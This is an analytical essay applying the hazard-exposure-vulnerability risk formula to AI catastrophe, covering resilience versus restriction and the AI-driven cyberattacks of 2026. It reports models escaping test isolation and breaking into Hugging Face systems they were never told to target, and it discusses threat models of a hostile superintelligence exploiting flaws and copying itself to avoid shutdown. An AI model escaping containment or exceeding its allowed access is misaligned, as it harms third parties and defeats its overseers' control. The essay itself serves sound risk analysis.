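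A commenter on *Philanthropy to the right of boom* guessed that response and resilience each receive perhaps a hundredth as much as prevention, but added that neglect doesn't prove they are good value. Diminishing returns make it more likely that they are. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in spending on prevention always lowered the chance of nuclear war by twice the percentage that a 1 per cent increase in spending on response and resilience lowered the harm. The best split would then be two to one in favour of prevention. A split of 29 to 1 would be best only if the effect of prevention spending were 29 times as large. Nobody has shown that it is, and there have been too few nuclear wars to measure it.

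## Artificial intelligence as a hard case for the formula

Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to place in the formula because, unlike an asteroid, it can be a hazard or a defence depending on who uses it. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, can help a criminal exploit them or an engineer fix them. A more capable AI system may also find weaknesses that a less capable one would have missed, so hazard and vulnerability can rise together.

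### Dividing by the ability to cope

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) made an early attempt to apply the formula to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who wanted to know whether their work made a catastrophe less likely. They multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but add that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". They then match four kinds of safety research to the factors.

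| Research | Aim | Factor it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make AI systems less inclined to deceive people, seek power or pursue harmful goals | Hazard |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour | Exposure |
| Robustness | Help systems withstand attacks and unusual situations | Vulnerability |
| Systemic safety | Improve the institutions around AI and guard against malicious uses | All three |

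The second row is debatable, because if the hazard is the event that starts the harm, an alarm that lets operators stop a model before it does anything dangerous lowers the hazard.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

They point out that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so they conclude that the equation makes its risk "limitlessly great".

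If risk is divided by the ability to cope, it grows without limit as that ability shrinks towards zero, however small the other factors are. Halving an infinite risk leaves it infinite, so the formula would wrongly suggest that alignment research achieves nothing. It makes more sense to set vulnerability at 1 when nobody can cope. The risk is then the probability of losing control multiplied by everything people would lose, so halving the probability halves the risk.

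Another part of the same paper works better. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A 99 per cent chance of success has two nines, a 99.9 per cent chance has three, and a probability of success p has −log₁₀(1 − p). A civilisation with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding permanent disaster each year would last about 100 years on average and have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. A third nine would raise the average to about 1,000 years and the chance to 90 per cent. This calculation needs no figure for coping, because nobody recovers from a permanent disaster.

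### Lesser systems and weak institutions

Most research on AI catastrophes has focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Liu and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could by itself cause an existential catastrophe but deny that such a catastrophe requires one, in line with their general argument about modest shocks.

AI-assisted surveillance could lower one risk while raising two others. It could help the police catch someone who was engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government identify people to arrest, or reveal weapons that a nuclear power had believed safe from attack, which might make that power quicker to use them. Total risk could therefore rise or fall.

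They also worry about less than catastrophic harms, such as unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda. These could make the public so distrustful that governments rush through bad regulation, or damage relations between countries so much that they stop cooperating on engineered diseases and climate change. AI would then make societies more vulnerable to hazards that don't involve computers.

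*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a similar path, in which smaller disruptions build up and gradually push societies past critical thresholds. The paper calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, an open takeover by AI. But damage accumulates only if it comes faster than people repair it. If disruptions weakened a country's institutions by 3 per cent a year and reforms restored 2 per cent, the institutions would lose half their strength in about 70 years, but they would lose none if reforms restored the full 3 per cent. Nobody has measured either rate, so the accumulative path is plausible, but its probability is unknown.

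### One measure for each factor

Training safer models lowers the hazard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved the model's alignment. It also added monitoring before restoring limited access.

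However, a model that reliably does what its user wants may also help a criminal. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the system goes rogue. He thinks much alignment research speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, this research lowers the hazard from disobedient systems but raises the hazard from people, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

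Keeping a model off the internet lowers exposure. In October 2026, OpenAI decided to stop giving its most advanced ("frontier") models internet access during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the decision to a series of incidents. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the wider system, which can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Cutting off internet access during training protects outsiders only until release, when customers connect the model to their own files and to the internet.

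Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test of its models' hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

Repairing a software flaw lowers vulnerability because the repair, once users install it, closes the flaw to every attacker, human or AI. The programmers who maintain Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month in autumn 2026. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave that figure in a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

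### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for concentrating on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they proposed resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They warned that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would do much harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

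*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that AI lacks the bottleneck that lets governments restrict nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas the main AI techniques are public and rivals can match the leading models within months. Companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, a government would have to ban open-weight models, license new models and keep tightening the rules as the technology improved. Even then, a cheaper way of training models could make all these controls ineffective.

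Kapoor and Narayanan also draw on the history of computer security. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. When worms spread through the early internet, engineers responded with better browsers, automatic testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that detect some flaws far faster than people can. Defenders gained from these programs because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

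That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because many of the older programs find inputs that make software crash, but a person must still work out how to use the crash to break in. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, can do much of that work too.

Kapoor and Narayanan's other main example is biology. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would work whether or not the attacker had help from AI. They call this resilience, but these measures prevent attacks rather than help people survive them, so in the formula they reduce the hazard. Their dispute with supporters of restriction is therefore partly about hazard and vulnerability, and partly about whether to intervene on the AI model or on the later steps an attacker has to take.

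They concede that for a brief period in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI, and they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), on 10 November to announce a new research organisation. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and want it to become central. They count alignment as one defence among several, and expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available.

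The essay of May 2026 replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their economic argument but not their view of safety. As they summarise him, Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. This is a serious objection to relying on resilience, since it is hard to prepare for an attack that nobody knows is possible. Unexpected abilities also make restriction difficult, because a regulator can't ban an ability that nobody has noticed yet.

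Two other replies dispute the premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for a different reason, which is that slowing down one's own defences is especially dangerous if AI is abnormally powerful. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the whole disagreement depends on whether AI will eventually surpass people at everything they can do. That post is mainly about jobs, but the same question matters for security, because a defence that depends on human experts will fall behind if AI surpasses them.

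The two policies can support each other. Suppose that restricting a new model delays its spread to criminals by six months. If no new flaws appear and programmers repair 5 per cent of the remaining ones each month, they will remove about a quarter of the flaws during the delay. At 30 per cent a month, they will remove almost nine tenths. The delay therefore helps much more when repairs are fast. OpenAI makes a similar case when it describes the present as a "defender's window", although it also sells tools that defenders would use.

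### What the cyberattacks of 2026 showed

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers were using software designed to test an organisation's own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This software works faster than human attackers, searches exhaustively and costs little to run.

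The report partly supports the case for resilience. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The illegal resellers also show how people get round restrictions on access.

But organisations have known about good practice for decades, and many still don't follow it. The NCSC's announcement of its annual review, *Cyber chief*, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving them exposed. A preventable attack does as much damage as any other. Supporters of restriction can add that open models helped to make the attacks cheap, so releasing them did some harm.

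The NCSC could also judge only the attacks it knew about, and a stealthy attack through an unknown flaw is less likely to be among them, so "nearly everything" probably overstates how much good practice would prevent. The present tools are easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that later ones might not be.

AI is speeding up repairs as well as attacks. In the speech that Martin reported on 3 November, Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But a repair protects nobody until users install it, and software makers can't repair every weakness. For example, the NCSC says AI can now find a forgotten access key in minutes, and only the organisation that left the key exposed can cancel it.

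Attackers are also freer than defenders to let AI act by itself. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has warned of this, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the wrong computer, but a hospital that let one shut down the wrong server could harm its patients.

The danger grew again within a week of the November report. On 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC told every organisation to reassess its risk. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test made by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC advised organisations to connect less of their equipment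 to the internet, which lowers exposure, and to install security fixes within hours, which lowers vulnerability.

### An adversary more capable than its defenders

Engineers can draw a damage curve for a building and expect it to hold for the next earthquake of the same strength, because earthquakes don't seek out a building's weaknesses. Brown and Cox showed that this assumption already fails for human attackers, who choose their targets. It would fail more thoroughly for an AI system more capable than the people defending against it, because the system could find weaknesses they didn't know they had.

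Suppose that a power company's software contains a number of flaws, any one of which would let an attacker shut down the grid. If the attacker has a chance q of finding each flaw, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one of n flaws is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance of finding each flaw | 100 flaws | 10 flaws | 1 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 40% | 5% |
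| 50% | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 50% |

Repairing 90 of the 100 flaws prevents about nine tenths of the break-ins by the weakest attacker but almost none by the strongest. The company has the same software in each column, but how vulnerable it is depends on who attacks. Multiplying a hazard score by a fixed vulnerability score would leave out this dependence.

The extreme form of the argument is that a hostile superintelligence would find any remaining weakness, so no amount of resilience would be enough. Only preventing such a system, or making sure it was not hostile, would help. The argument is strong but depends on several assumptions.

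It assumes that the system is more capable than everyone defending against it combined, including the AI systems that work for them. If the power company's engineers first ran an equally good system over their software ten times and repaired everything it found, the strongest attacker's chance of success would fall from almost 100 per cent to about 5 per cent. This calculation treats every search as independent. A superior attacker might recognise a kind of flaw that the defenders' system would miss every time, and then the ten searches would not help. They also would not help much if the engineers left most of the flaws they found unrepaired.

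The argument also assumes that some remaining weakness is enough for a catastrophe. Breaking into a laboratory's computers doesn't produce a virus, because somebody still has to obtain materials and do the work. A superior system might persuade or pay people to do it, but every extra step takes time and gives others a chance to notice. Noticing helps only if defenders can shut the system down, and by then it might have copied itself elsewhere.

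Finally, the system has to be hostile, or controlled by someone who is. Capability alone is not enough, so alignment matters most in the case where resilience helps least. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan limits his defense of the view of AI as a normal technology, holding it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI systems begin to improve themselves.

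### Misuse and accidents

Most people who misuse AI face limits that a superintelligence might not. A criminal gang has a limited budget and usually wants money, so it will often give up on a well-defended hospital and try another. That protects the first hospital but may only move the harm, unless the others improve their defences too. Offline backups let a hospital restore its records however the attacker got in, so they remain useful when engineers have missed a flaw. Against a hostile system that nobody could stop, they would help only until the next attack.

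Resilience is more dependable against accidents, because a model that makes a mistake isn't searching for the one remaining weakness. Removing nine tenths of the ways a mistake could do damage may prevent about nine tenths of the damage. In the summer of 2026, models from four AI developers (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) reached real systems during security tests. Martin noted in a September article that most got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed. Ordinary precautions would have stopped many of these intrusions, even though the models were among the most advanced in the world.

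How much resilience can reduce existential risk from AI depends on which danger accounts for most of that risk. Suppose better preparation would cut the risk from misuse and accidents by 30 per cent but do nothing against a hostile superintelligence. If misuse and accidents make up four fifths of the total risk, the total falls by 24 per cent. If they make up one fifth and hostile superintelligence makes up the rest, the total falls by 6 per cent, whereas making a hostile superintelligence 10 per cent less likely would cut it by 8 per cent.
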